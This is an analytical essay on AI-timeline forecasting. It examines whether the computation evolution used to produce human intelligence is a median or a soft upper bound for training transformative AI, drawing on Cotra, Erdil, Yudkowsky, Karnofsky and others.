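Mills and colleagues surveyed the hard steps that researchers had proposed. The five most popular candidates were the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. The model predicts gaps that are equal on average, but these are a little too regular. For five random points in 5.6 billion years, the standard deviation should be about 0.8 billion. Five events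 are too few for their spacing to be strong evidence for or against the model.

A second reason to think these steps were hard is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations. The first species to make a transition may have filled the available niche and prevented later attempts, or other species may have made the same transition and died out without leaving a trace. They describe an amoeba, *Paulinella*, that acquired its own photosynthetic structures around 100 million years ago, long after the ancestor of plants had done the same. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would still think this had happened only once.

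Mills and colleagues suggest that people appeared so late because Earth couldn't support them earlier. The air contained almost no oxygen for the first half of the planet's history, which ruled out animals and probably complex cells. It has reliably held enough for people only for about the last 400 million years. If the window for people to evolve opened then, it lasts 1.5 billion years, and people appeared roughly a quarter of the way through. That removes the coincidence Carter wanted to explain, and with it his reason for believing in hard steps.

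Mills and colleagues present this as an alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation. They don't show that any of the five transitions was likely, and the rise of oxygen may have been lucky too. But that kind of luck wouldn't add much to the computation an engineer would need, because computers don't depend on oxygen.

In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) discuss the reassessment but still believe in hard steps, and think researchers have been looking at the wrong ones. Their two candidates are the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to Carter's original pair. In each case, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. A cell's genes, for instance, specify the machinery that reads genes. They therefore conjecture that only a narrow path leads to a working combination of the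 two, but they give no probability for it.

Cotra's figure starts with the first neuron, so luck in the origin of the genetic code, billions of years earlier, would make no difference to it. Luck in the evolution of language could make a large difference to how much computation a rerun of evolution would need, because the rerun would have to produce language from nothing. It would matter less to engineers who can train their systems on what people have already written.

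### From planets to orders of magnitude

Erdil tried to turn all this into a number in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. The obvious method is to divide by p, as above, but one commenter pointed out that N searches running in parallel are worth much less than a single search that runs N times as long. (Ahuja and Schmidt credit this to John Schulman, who is not the Carl Shulman of Shulman and Bostrom.)

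Suppose intelligence takes two hard steps, each with an average wait of 1,000 billion years, and planets stay habitable for one billion years. The chance of completing both in time is about one in two million, so it would take about two million planets, on average, to produce intelligence once. A single planet that stayed habitable would complete both steps in about 2,000 billion years, which is a thousandth as many years of evolution in total. This takes less evolution because the planet stays habitable long enough for the second step to follow the first, while nearly all the short-lived planets lose any progress when they become uninhabitable. A programmer could get the same benefit by saving the simulation after each step, if someone could recognise the step when it happened.

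In general, the chance of completing n hard steps in a short time T is proportional to T^n. To raise a very small chance p to something like even odds, the search has to run longer by a factor of roughly

(1/p)^(1/n)

To estimate p, Erdil used Hanson's model of "grabby" civilisations, which expand through space and visibly change the regions they occupy. Hanson estimates that they start about a billion light-years apart. A region that wide contains about 10^20 planets, so Erdil gave each planet one chance in 10^20 of producing such a civilisation over about ten billion years. The next table applies this estimate to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

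| Number of hard steps | Search must be longer by | Corrected total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |
| 12 | 50 | 5 × 10^42 |

Erdil preferred ten hard steps, which makes the correction a factor of 100. Ahuja and Schmidt cite Hanson's estimate of about six, with a plausible range of 3 to 12, and report that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude. That would put the evolution anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. The upper figure holds only if there were at least three or four hard steps, since one or two would make the correction far larger.

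The value of p is also uncertain. Intelligent species that never expand don't count as grabby, so intelligence itself could be much more common than one planet in 10^20. Not having seen any aliens is only weak evidence about how common it is. In the simulations in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), the median chance of contact was under 42% even when habitable planets were common, and under 6% if those planets typically take as long as Earth did to produce a space age.

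The formula also assumes that the steps are equally hard, which is a more serious weakness. Suppose that ten steps each take 100 times the available time on average. A single long search would complete them all in about 1,000 times the available time. Now suppose that nine of the steps take ten times the available time and the tenth takes 10^11 times. The chance that one planet completes all ten in time is about the same, because it depends on the product of the averages. But the long search now needs about 10^11 times the available time, because the hardest step alone takes that long on average. Hanson's locks show why we can't rule this out from the dates. Erdil's correction is therefore closer to a minimum for a given p and number of steps than to a best estimate.

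### Whether the last step was lucky

The case for the low end of the range, which is no correction, depends on when the important abilities evolved. Erdil argues that if hard steps are hundreds of millions of years apart, the change from apes to humans was too quick to have been one. He estimates that it could be typical of hard steps only if there had been about a hundred of them, which doesn't fit with the time Earth has left. So if everything that matters for general intelligence appeared in the last ten million years, luck played little part in it. This removes the correction only if engineers can get everything older than that without much searching, because any luck involved in producing the ape's brain would otherwise still count.

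The blog post *Computation complexity of AGI design* takes the opposite view. It argues that finding a generally intelligent program may be an intractable problem, which evolution solved only because it had an enormous number of planets to try. To fit the evolutionary timeline, the post divides intelligence into a hard module, which appeared by luck in an ape-like ancestor, and an easy module, which natural selection then quickly improved. One commenter objected that chimpanzees already solve problems and show self-awareness, so the lucky step should have come earlier. Progress in AI has also made the claim that the problem is intractable much harder to defend.

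Still, the idea of two modules exposes a gap in Erdil's argument. A hard step that happened recently may have been possible for a long time before that, and its probability depends on how long. With five hard steps in 5.6 billion years, the chance that a given one happens within 6 million years of becoming possible is about 0.5%, so a lucky step that only an ape could have taken is very unlikely. But the post suggests that the last prerequisite may have been hands, which it dates to about 100 million years ago. The chance of the step happening within that longer period is about 9%.

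## Reading the total as an upper bound or as a median

Engineers might need less computation than evolution used, because their methods are better. They might also need more, because they have to simulate surroundings that nature provided and can't count on Earth's luck. Each of these factors multiplies or divides the total, so taking logarithms to base 10 turns them into a sum:

log(requirement) = log(evolution's total) − savings from better methods + costs evolution did not pay

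If the total is Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, the savings reduce it by ten orders of magnitude, and the extra requirements raise it by four, then training a transformative AI takes 10^35 FLOP.

Nobody knows how much computation would be saved or how much extra would be needed, but a forecaster can judge which amount is likely to be larger. If the savings are probably larger, the requirement is probably below 10^41 FLOP, and the total is a soft upper bound. If either is equally likely to be larger, the requirement is as likely to be above 10^41 FLOP as below it, and the total is the median. People who agree on all the estimates behind the total, including those for worms and synapses, can still disagree about which reading is right.

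Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the difference between the two, savings minus extra costs, follows a bell curve.

| Central estimate of the difference | Standard deviation | Chance that the requirement is below 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 98% |
| 5 | 5 | 84% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% |
| 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 50% |

More uncertainty makes the total less reliable as an upper bound, but doesn't by itself make it a median. Calling it a median means claiming that, on the central estimate, better methods reduce the computation needed by about as much as the extra requirements increase it.

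The count could also be wrong, since plausible inputs give anything from 10^39 to 2 × 10^44 FLOP. The estimate could be too high or too low, which makes the median reading look more natural than it is. But errors in the count don't affect whether engineers search better than natural selection.

### Cotra's case for a soft upper bound

Under Cotra's definition of the evolution anchor, which Sempere quotes, we should expect our methods to be "about as efficient as natural selection". Taken literally, this means they would need about as much computation as evolution used, which makes 10^41 FLOP the median. But in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Cotra described the anchor as the conservative, high end of her range.

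The total belongs at the high end because engineers can do anything natural selection does. They can vary designs at random and keep the ones that work, but they can also study why a design failed or borrow a part from another. They should therefore need no more search than natural selection did to find something equally good. This is only a soft bound, because natural selection also had a planet to work on and a vast range of possible bodies and brains to try. *Biological Anchors External Review by Jennifer Lin* warns that the bound could fail if engineers can't specify a suitable range of designs to search.

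Some of Cotra's other reasoning seems to conflict with this. She told Filan that human designs tend to be worse than their natural equivalents. Eyes are smaller than cameras, take less energy to make, and see in finer detail. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but are far more expensive to produce. Filan asked how nature could do better than people, who are so much smarter. Cotra answered that a tiny fraction of humanity has worked on cameras for about a hundred years, while evolution has had billions of years.

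She used comparisons like these to estimate how large a transformative model would have to be. The model could be less capable than a person, which lowers the estimate by about one order of magnitude, but human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, which raises it. Her median estimate was therefore that the model would need ten times as much compute to run as a human brain uses.

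These comparisons are between finished products, though, and the upper bound depends on the efficiency of the search. An artificial brain that takes ten times as much computation to run adds one order of magnitude to the computation needed. The camera's short history is evidence of savings, since a century is only a ten-millionth of a billion years, and it shows that people can search much faster than nature and still end up with a worse product. But we can't use it to estimate the savings for a mind, because it measures time rather than computation and because camera makers understood optics.

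Cotra wasn't certain that the total was an upper bound. In a passage from her report, quoted in a comment on Sempere's post, she expected some machine learning researchers to argue that engineers will need substantially more computation than all animal brains performed. She disagreed, but thought the evolution anchor should give this possibility considerable weight.

### What a weight of 10% does

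Cotra's model combines her six hypotheses by giving each a probability. The next table lists them in order of the central estimates Epoch AI reports. Compared with the rough figures Cotra gave Filan, Epoch AI's are ten times higher for the short horizon and ten times lower for the long horizon.

| Hypothesis | Central estimate, FLOP | Weight | Cumulative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
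| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 30% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than any of these | none | 10% | 100% |

The cumulative weight passes 50% at the medium horizon, so the median for the whole model is somewhere near 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about three million times lower than evolution's total. (This treats each hypothesis as a single number, although Cotra gave each one a wide spread.)

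The figure of 10^41 FLOP is the median of the evolution hypothesis, but the model as a whole treats it as a soft upper bound. Cotra gives the evolution hypothesis a weight of 10%, half of which is above 10^41 FLOP. The 10% she reserves for the possibility that all her anchors are too low is also above it. With a little more from the upper end of the long-horizon estimates, the total above 10^41 FLOP is slightly over 15%, which leaves a chance of just under 85% that the requirement is lower.

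Cotra's 10% weight on the evolution anchor has almost no effect on the overall median. If she had dropped the anchor and scaled up the other weights in proportion, the median would still be at the medium horizon. The weight on evolution would have to pass 25% to move the median up to the long horizon, and about 44% to move it to 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra made similar checks, first weighting all the anchors equally and then using only the three neural network anchors, and got a similar median each time. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective likewise finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

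The weight on the evolution anchor has more influence on the chance that AI takes a very long time. Cotra was more interested in the chance that it arrives soon, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years. This may be why she could spend so little time on the evolution anchor. She called the choice of weights the most subjective part of the exercise, and most of her critics concentrated on it. Some thought the lifetime anchor would prove right, and others thought AI would require at least as much computation as evolution's total.

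The model as a whole is similarly ambiguous. Epoch AI says its dates could be seen as a soft upper bound, because training one giant network is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI, and someone may find a way that needs less computation. Cotra agreed that AI might arrive sooner for this reason, for instance through several specialised models working together, but she also thought a shortage of training data or suitable environments could delay it. She took her result as a central estimate, which in effect assumes that these unmodelled factors roughly balance.

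### The argument for the median

Yudkowsky wrote the most explicit argument for centring a forecast on evolution's total, though he rejects it. It appears in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue in which he argues with imagined opponents. Some of them represent real people or organisations, but he invented nearly all of their lines. In a section set in about 2006, an unnamed speaker says that evolution used 10^43 operations and concludes that human-level AI is nowhere near. Yudkowsky notes that he remembers only that the figure was "10^40-something".

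Another character, Humbali, then defends 10^43 as the centre of a forecast. Humbali is a caricature of people who appeal to humility in place of an argument. Put together from several speeches, the reasoning is:

1. A forecaster who is unsure should start from a base rate, meaning how similar cases have turned out, and evolution's total is the only one available.
2. The estimate may contain unknown errors, but they are as likely to make it too low as too high.
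3. Humility about those errors should therefore widen the forecast and leave its centre at 10^43 operations.

A base rate usually comes from many similar cases, such as the share of past building projects that finished late. Evolution is a single case, and Yudkowsky denies that it is similar enough to AI development to be useful. He points out that nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers could have the 20 watts that a brain runs on.

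Evolution's total is also not the only figure on which a forecast could be centred. Humbali first defended Moravec's estimate for running a brain as the only base rate available, then switched to evolution after admitting that Moravec's estimate was the wrong quantity. A forecaster who gave equal weight to evolution's 10^43 FLOP and to the 10^24 FLOP that one brain performs while growing up would centre the forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. A forecaster can't choose between these by being humble, and the choice can move the centre by ten orders of magnitude or more.

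The third step follows from the second, because allowing for errors won't move the median if they are equally likely in both directions. But a wider forecast isn't always a more modest one. In Yudkowsky's example, people have gone at least 50,000 years without building human-level AI, so somebody might guess that it will take about another 50,000. This forecast is extremely spread out, yet it implies about a 99% chance that no such AI will arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali admits would be overconfident.

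A wide forecast centred on 10^43 FLOP has the same problem. If its standard deviation is five orders of magnitude, it gives only a 2% chance that training takes less than 10^33 FLOP, while Cotra's weights give roughly 25%. The wide forecast also gives even odds that engineers, with everything they know, will need more computation than evolution used without any knowledge. Someone could hold that view but would need a reason for it.

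### Why the errors have a direction

The median reading therefore depends mostly on the claim that errors are equally likely in both directions. Yudkowsky replies that knowledge mostly accumulates. At any time, some known method of building a mind, however impractical, requires the least computation. Researchers will switch to a new method if it requires less and ignore it if it requires more, so the lowest known requirement can fall but should rarely rise.

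He suggests that in 1960 people understood so little about brains that, given an unlimited computer, the method needing the least computation might have been to evolve programs until some were intelligent, using 10^43 operations. Anyone who still used that figure as a median decades later would be assuming that everything researchers had learned in between was as likely to increase the number of operations needed as to reduce it.

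One can make this argument without predicting what researchers will discover. Yudkowsky says he thought the 2006 figure was ridiculously high at the time, even though he hadn't foreseen the rise of gradient descent. Re-evolving a mind was attractive only because it required no idea of how to design one, and somebody would probably have such an idea eventually.

He also mentions mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a network into specialised parts, as one way researchers might reduce the computation needed for training, though he didn't expect it to succeed. He was right that researchers would find ways to reduce that computation, but wrong about this technique, which many of the largest language models now use.

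Cotra's forecast turned out to be wrong in the direction he predicted. Her model assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but Astral Codex Ten reports that they became about three times as efficient each year. Her smaller errors also made AI seem further away than it was.

However, the computation required could fall as knowledge accumulates but start so high that it still exceeds evolution's total. Suppose the most efficient method known in 1960 would have taken 10^50 operations. Progress worth seven orders of magnitude would have reduced that only to 10^43. Treating evolution's total as an upper bound therefore also requires assuming that an evolutionary search would have worked with about as much computation as evolution used. The main reasons to doubt this are that the search might need extra computation to simulate the surroundings and to make up for any luck evolution may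 have had.

Learning more can also show that a problem is harder than it seemed. In the dialogue, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy asks why Yudkowsky wouldn't have used the same reasoning in 1988 to tell Moravec that engineers would improve on biology, and that AI would therefore arrive before 2010. Yudkowsky grants that the criticism has some weight, and recalls once having a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005". Moravec's estimate had left out training, and including it raised the requirement enormously.

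That mistake can't recur with the evolution anchor, because its total is already an estimate of the computation used in search. If the total is too low because of an omission, the omission must be something other than search. This makes the argument about accumulating knowledge more convincing for the evolution anchor than it would have been for Moravec's figure.

### Too high, but not an upper bound

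Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy's forecast of 2050 is predictably too late but denies that it is a soft upper bound. The Open Philanthropy character tells him to choose between the two claims. The same problem arises if he calls 10^43 operations a predictable overestimate but not a soft upper bound. In the equation, an estimate is probably too high if the computation saved probably exceeds the extra computation needed, and the same condition makes it a soft upper bound.

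He rejects the upper bound because he thinks the method might never work. He suspected that GPT-3's architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. If a method has such a limit, no amount of computation will get past it. But someone who thinks such a limit is likely can't also be confident that the estimate is too high.

Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" to his opponent's point. He then separates his claim that biological estimates provide very little evidence about when AI will arrive from his claim that Open Philanthropy's dates are too late, which he bases on his own model of how AI will develop. The two claims are consistent, but he has given up the idea that the biological estimate itself can be used to tell whether it is too high or too low.

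He didn't need to give up so much for evolution's total. GPT-3's architecture might have had a ceiling below human intelligence, but evolution did produce people, so a close enough repetition of it would work with enough computation, though how much is uncertain. The ceiling he suspected hasn't appeared either. Models in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, and Astral Codex Ten says the scaling laws have mostly held without the sort of new paradigm he expected.

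Later in the dialogue, Yudkowsky himself treats evolution's total as an upper limit and not a midpoint. He suggests that people who insist on biological figures should use two, the computation that evolution used to invent brains and the computation that one brain uses. In this picture, the computation required for AI falls from the first figure towards the second as knowledge grows. He calls both anchors bad and doesn't think the movement between them can be timed.

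### Bounding the date

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the criticisms of Cotra's model but still finds it useful. He contrasts it with climate models, which, as he understands them, are meant to include every major influence on temperature and so produce a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out things that will almost certainly matter, such as how hard it is to set up the training. It also assumes that one enormous run of trial and error will produce transformative AI, which he thinks unlikely.

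He therefore uses the model's figures to judge how surprising it would be if transformative AI hadn't arrived by a given year, and which probabilities he would find hard to understand. He doesn't read the model's median as the most likely date.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
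| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

Evolution's total matters only for Karnofsky's 2100 forecast. Cotra projects that by then somebody could afford as many operations as all animals in history have performed. For his 2060 forecast, Karnofsky relies on the large training runs in the neural network anchors, which he thinks will be affordable by then.

Two-thirds is a cautious figure. If evolution's total were a strict upper bound and computation were the only obstacle, AI would be certain once that much computation was affordable. Karnofsky allows for other obstacles, such as a shortage of suitable training data or tasks that can't be learned by trial and error. He also lowers his estimates because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof. He says that if he would be mildly surprised for something not to happen, he would usually give it a probability of 60% to 65%,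 but he reduced this to 50% for AI by 2060.

A forecast that uses the total as an upper bound is much less sensitive to errors in the total. A commenter on Sempere's post said that raising the evolution anchor by six orders of magnitude would make only a minor difference to people who treated it as a loose upper limit. The commenter thought that even a few orders of magnitude could delay the expected date by decades or centuries for people who put much of their probability near the anchor and waited for computing to reach it.

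An upper bound provides less information than a median. If the requirement is probably below 10^41 FLOP, then 10^60 is unlikely, but 10^26 and 10^40 are both possible. To estimate a median, a forecaster also needs a lower limit and a view of how likely the values in between are. For example, if the requirement is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude from the 10^24 FLOP of one human upbringing to evolution's 10^41, its median is about 3 × 10^32. Raising the upper limit by six orders of magnitude would raise that median by three.

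## The objection that engineers use computation differently

Whether we treat the computation evolution used as a median or an upper bound, we assume that it is worth comparing with what engineers will need. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky calls evolution's total irrelevant, however carefully calculated, because AI designers will use computation so differently from natural selection.

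### The 20-watt argument

He makes the case with an example about energy:

1. A human brain runs on about 20 watts.
2. Nobody concludes that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.
3. If matching biology's use of a resource were a sound way to forecast AI, it would work for energy as well as for computation.
4. It fails for energy because brains and computers use energy in such different ways.
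5. They use computation just as differently, so matching computation should fail too.

The fourth step is easy to accept because people understand both mechanisms. A person digests food and turns it into ATP, the molecule that powers cells, and neurons use the ATP to pump charged atoms back across their membranes after each signal. A chip draws current from a socket, and its transistors switch the current on and off. But nobody in 2021 could describe in the same detail how a brain turns operations into thought, or how the first human-level AI would. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison of computation looks reasonable only because of this ignorance. He writes that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock," meaning that not knowing how either system works is no reason to expect them to need similar amounts of computation.

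He adds that forecasters can predict how learning more would change their views. In his view, almost any detail about how brains and AI systems use computation would reveal another large difference between them and make the comparison look worse. Someone who expects to lose confidence in a method after learning nearly anything about it should have less confidence in it already. This argument is persuasive if the details would all weaken the comparison. Some might strengthen it, since artificial neural networks began as imitations of real neurons and engineers still borrow ideas from the brain.

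Twenty watts is the power needed to run a brain, so the example is closest to Moravec's forecast. Restating the other anchors in terms of energy gives very different results. Over 32 years, a brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $1,000 worth of electricity at American household prices. The nervous systems of Cotra's worms, at 2 × 10^11 watts for 10^16 seconds, used 2 × 10^27 joules, which is almost 20 million years of the world's current electricity generation. Measured in energy, the lifetime anchor is absurdly easy to satisfy and the evolution anchor seems absurdly hard. The 20-watt argument is therefore a reason to distrust the evolution anchor, but it doesn't show whether the anchor is too low or too high.

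### Hardware, knowledge and the hardware required

Yudkowsky's own account of when AI will arrive has three factors. One is how much computing power is available, which has risen steadily enough to graph. Another is how much researchers know about thinking and algorithms, which is much harder to measure. The last is how much computing power it takes to build AI at each level of knowledge, and he says we know almost nothing about that. AI becomes possible when

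hardware available ≥ hardware required at the current level of knowledge

He illustrates the problem with his joke "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum.

The computation needed to produce intelligence depends on how much is already known about how to do it, and evolution provides at most one data point, the amount needed with no knowledge. Even if we were certain that this amount was 10^41 FLOP, we wouldn't know how far research has lowered it. A large training run in 2026 uses about 10^26 FLOP. If everything researchers have learned has lowered the requirement by 15 orders of magnitude, they could train a transformative AI today, but if it has lowered it by only five, they still need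 ten billion times more computation.

In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of the debate, Scott Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who makes this kind of mistake about spaceships. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist expects ships to do the same once they are as big as the Moon. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ships were doubling in length roughly every 18 years. The scientist thinks the Moon is 350 kilometres wide, about a tenth of its true width. Ships would need 10.8 more doublings to reach that size, which puts the first spaceship in 2052, the same year as the median in Cotra's report. Alexander admits that he adjusted the numbers to get that date.

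The example exaggerates the problem, because making a ship longer doesn't help it leave the Earth, whereas more computation can make up for a lack of knowledge. Alexander points out that somebody with enough computing power could rerun evolution, or play Go by searching every possible sequence of moves. On this view, most of what researchers learn is how to do the same things with less computation. Cotra's model already included this by assuming that the computation required for a given task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that he expects AI builders to find a different method, rather than a more efficient version of the one she imagined, and that her estimates of network size and training data may not apply to it.

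A 2026 reply to Alexander, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, explains why careful work on the other inputs wouldn't fix this. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. But one hopelessly wrong guess spoils the result, however good the others are. The reply cites the nematodes as the sign that Cotra's method was unrealistic, arguing that a worm's computation has no bearing on how people evolved. That is too strong, since the side branches were part of the search. A worse problem is the ratio between the computation evolution used and the amount engineers will need, because better data on worms wouldn't help anyone estimate it.

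### Whether energy is a fair comparison

Karnofsky replied that he would take an energy-based forecast seriously in a world where energy behaved as computation does in ours. *Biological Anchors* quotes his conditions. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, not counting wasted power. Its power use would have to first come within a few orders of magnitude of a brain's at around the time it began to succeed at tasks like vision and speech recognition. And there would have to be no better measure. In the real world, computation is a better measure, because Karnofsky would expect extra power to be useful mainly for extra computation.

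An H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain, but it draws up to 700 watts, 35 times the brain's 20. If a new chip performed the same operations on 20 watts, every program would still give the same answers. How intelligently a computer behaves therefore depends on the operations it performs, not on the energy it uses to perform them.

However, the number of operations also doesn't determine how intelligent a program is, because the algorithm makes an enormous difference. A computer could use 10^26 FLOP to multiply random numbers and learn nothing. Karnofsky's reply shows that computation is a better guide to intelligence than energy is, but not how much computation an unknown algorithm will need.

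One of his conditions is that AI should have roughly insect-like abilities when it uses insect-like amounts of the resource. It is hard to say whether computation meets this condition. Alexander reports that Cotra judged DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft to use about as much computation as a honeybee and to be about as impressive, but Alexander couldn't tell what the two were supposed to be impressive at. By contrast, in the part of Yudkowsky's dialogue set in 1988, his character argues that if having enough hardware made it easy to work out the software, supercomputers should already be doing better at matching the agility and eyesight of spiders.

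Alexander was more impressed by the comparisons in Cotra's report between natural and engineered products, which usually differ by no more than a few orders of magnitude. But he noted that the estimates span five orders of magnitude and change over time. A few decades ago, for example, solar panels were several orders of magnitude worse than leaves. He decided that the biological figures deserve some weight but didn't say how much. The comparisons matter less for evolution's total computation because they are between finished products.

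In a separate reply about evolution, Karnofsky found it hard to see how the total could be irrelevant when people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did. If so, the total is an upper bound on the computation people would need, even if their methods are nothing like evolution's. The 20-watt argument is therefore much stronger against using the total as an estimate than against using it as a bound.

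Yudkowsky is confident that a mind could run on fewer operations than a brain, partly because the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell disputed this in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, pointing out that Landauer's limit, the thermodynamic minimum, is too low for any computation that has to be fast and reliable. Another commenter answered that energy efficiency was irrelevant because the question was how many operations a mind needs. That answer is right, but it weakens Yudkowsky's argument as well as Cannell's, because Yudkowsky used energy efficiency to support a claim about the number of operations.

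His better reason is that a chip can perform far more consecutive steps per second than a brain can. A neuron rarely fires more than 200 times a second, so a brain must do anything it does at a glance in at most about 100 consecutive steps, and it compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion consecutive steps in a second. It can also imitate a parallel machine by taking the parallel steps in turn, while a slow parallel machine can't generally imitate a fast serial one. Some tasks should therefore take far fewer operations on a chip than in a brain. This is good evidence that matching a brain's FLOP/s isn't strictly necessary, but it has little bearing on how much search it takes to find the right program.

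### Whether better hardware brings better methods

In the most upvoted comment on the dialogue, Carl Shulman argued that forecasts should center on computing power even though methods matter too. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. Faster computers also improve the methods, because researchers can run more experiments and use algorithms that would have been useless on slower machines. Shulman concluded that hardware explains more of the progress than human effort does, especially if we include the software improvements that depended on hardware.

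Vanessa Kosoy doubted that this could pass some obvious tests. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the search method used in older chess programs, could match AlphaGo at Go if given a reasonable amount of extra computation. She also asked whether Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

Mark Xu answered that extra computation improves each algorithm only within a certain range, beyond which it helps little. A new algorithm may be only modestly more efficient within the old one's range. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving with amounts of computation that the old one couldn't use. If researchers usually find a suitable algorithm soon after hardware exceeds the previous one's range, progress will keep pace with hardware even though the algorithms change.

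Kosoy accepted that this could justify biological figures as upper bounds. If researchers reliably find the best algorithm for their hardware, they should match biology by the time they have as much computation as it used, and sooner if biology's algorithm was poor. But she found it suspicious that performance would rise smoothly across very different algorithms. She also thought the argument did not support Cotra's neural network anchors, because today's networks might soon reach the end of the range of computation over which they work well.

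In terms of Yudkowsky's three factors, Shulman and Xu are saying that knowledge depends largely on hardware. If so, a forecaster doesn't need a separate graph of knowledge, but still needs to know at what level of hardware AI becomes possible. Xu conceded that estimating this level in the FLOP of 2020 might be as misleading as estimating it in watts would have been in 1950.

Later forecasters have used the same link between hardware and knowledge. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in computing power also speeds up the development of algorithms. In a model like theirs, a slowdown in computing power delays AI both by limiting training runs and by slowing research. Since the link is an assumption of the model, its results aren't evidence that Shulman was right.

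### Two tests against the past

If knowledge acts as a steady discount, then older methods should be able to match newer ones with a predictable amount of extra computation. Yudkowsky proposed two tests. By his reading of Cotra's discount, it should be possible to:

- match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, with about twice its computation, using only techniques known by 2017 and no transformers (the type of network GPT-2 uses);
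- play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation, using only the technology of 2006.

He clearly didn't believe either. In 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers. The following year, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, combined 107 separate models. At the time there was no standard way to get better results by putting all that computation into one large model, as a modern researcher would expect the team to do.

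Gundlach and colleagues (2025) have since run something close to the GPT-2 test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured how much computation transformers and LSTMs, an earlier type of network for processing text, each needed to reduce prediction errors to a given level. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer for an easy target and 29 times for a harder one. They estimated a gap of about 77 times at the amounts of computation in use in 2017, and cited earlier estimates of 60 times and of 20 to 50 times.

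All of these are well above two, so Yudkowsky was right that the discount fails this test. The gap also grows with scale, and GPT-2 was a large model for its time, so an LSTM would probably have needed at least tens of times as much computation to match it. But this isn't enough to support his wider claim that we can't usefully compare how different methods use computation. Even a factor of 100 is only two orders of magnitude, and a forecaster could allow for that if it applied at every scale.

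The more serious difficulty for Cotra's model is that the proportion of computation an improvement saves can vary with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements, such as a better procedure for adjusting the network's settings, save about the same proportion at every scale they tested, which fits the model well. But the savings from the move to transformers depend on how far the developer scales up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on the same study, also treats that move as a huge change. It finds one other large correction, in 2022, when developers realised they had been making models too big for the amount of data they trained them on.

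In response to the tests, Cotra explained in a comment what her estimates for a given year meant. She imagines a large team of good researchers with as much money as they need and two to five years to work. The team can invent new techniques, which Yudkowsky's tests rule out. She thought such a team could have matched GPT-2 a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, but wasn't sure how much. Her definition is reasonable for forecasting, but it makes the discount almost impossible to test, because nobody knows what a team would have invented.

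The results also depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The table shows how much extra computation older methods would need if algorithms improved at a steady rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Methods two years old (GPT-2 test) | Methods ten years old (Go test) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra) | 1.7 times | 14 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 59,000 times |
| 6 times | 36 times | 60 million times |

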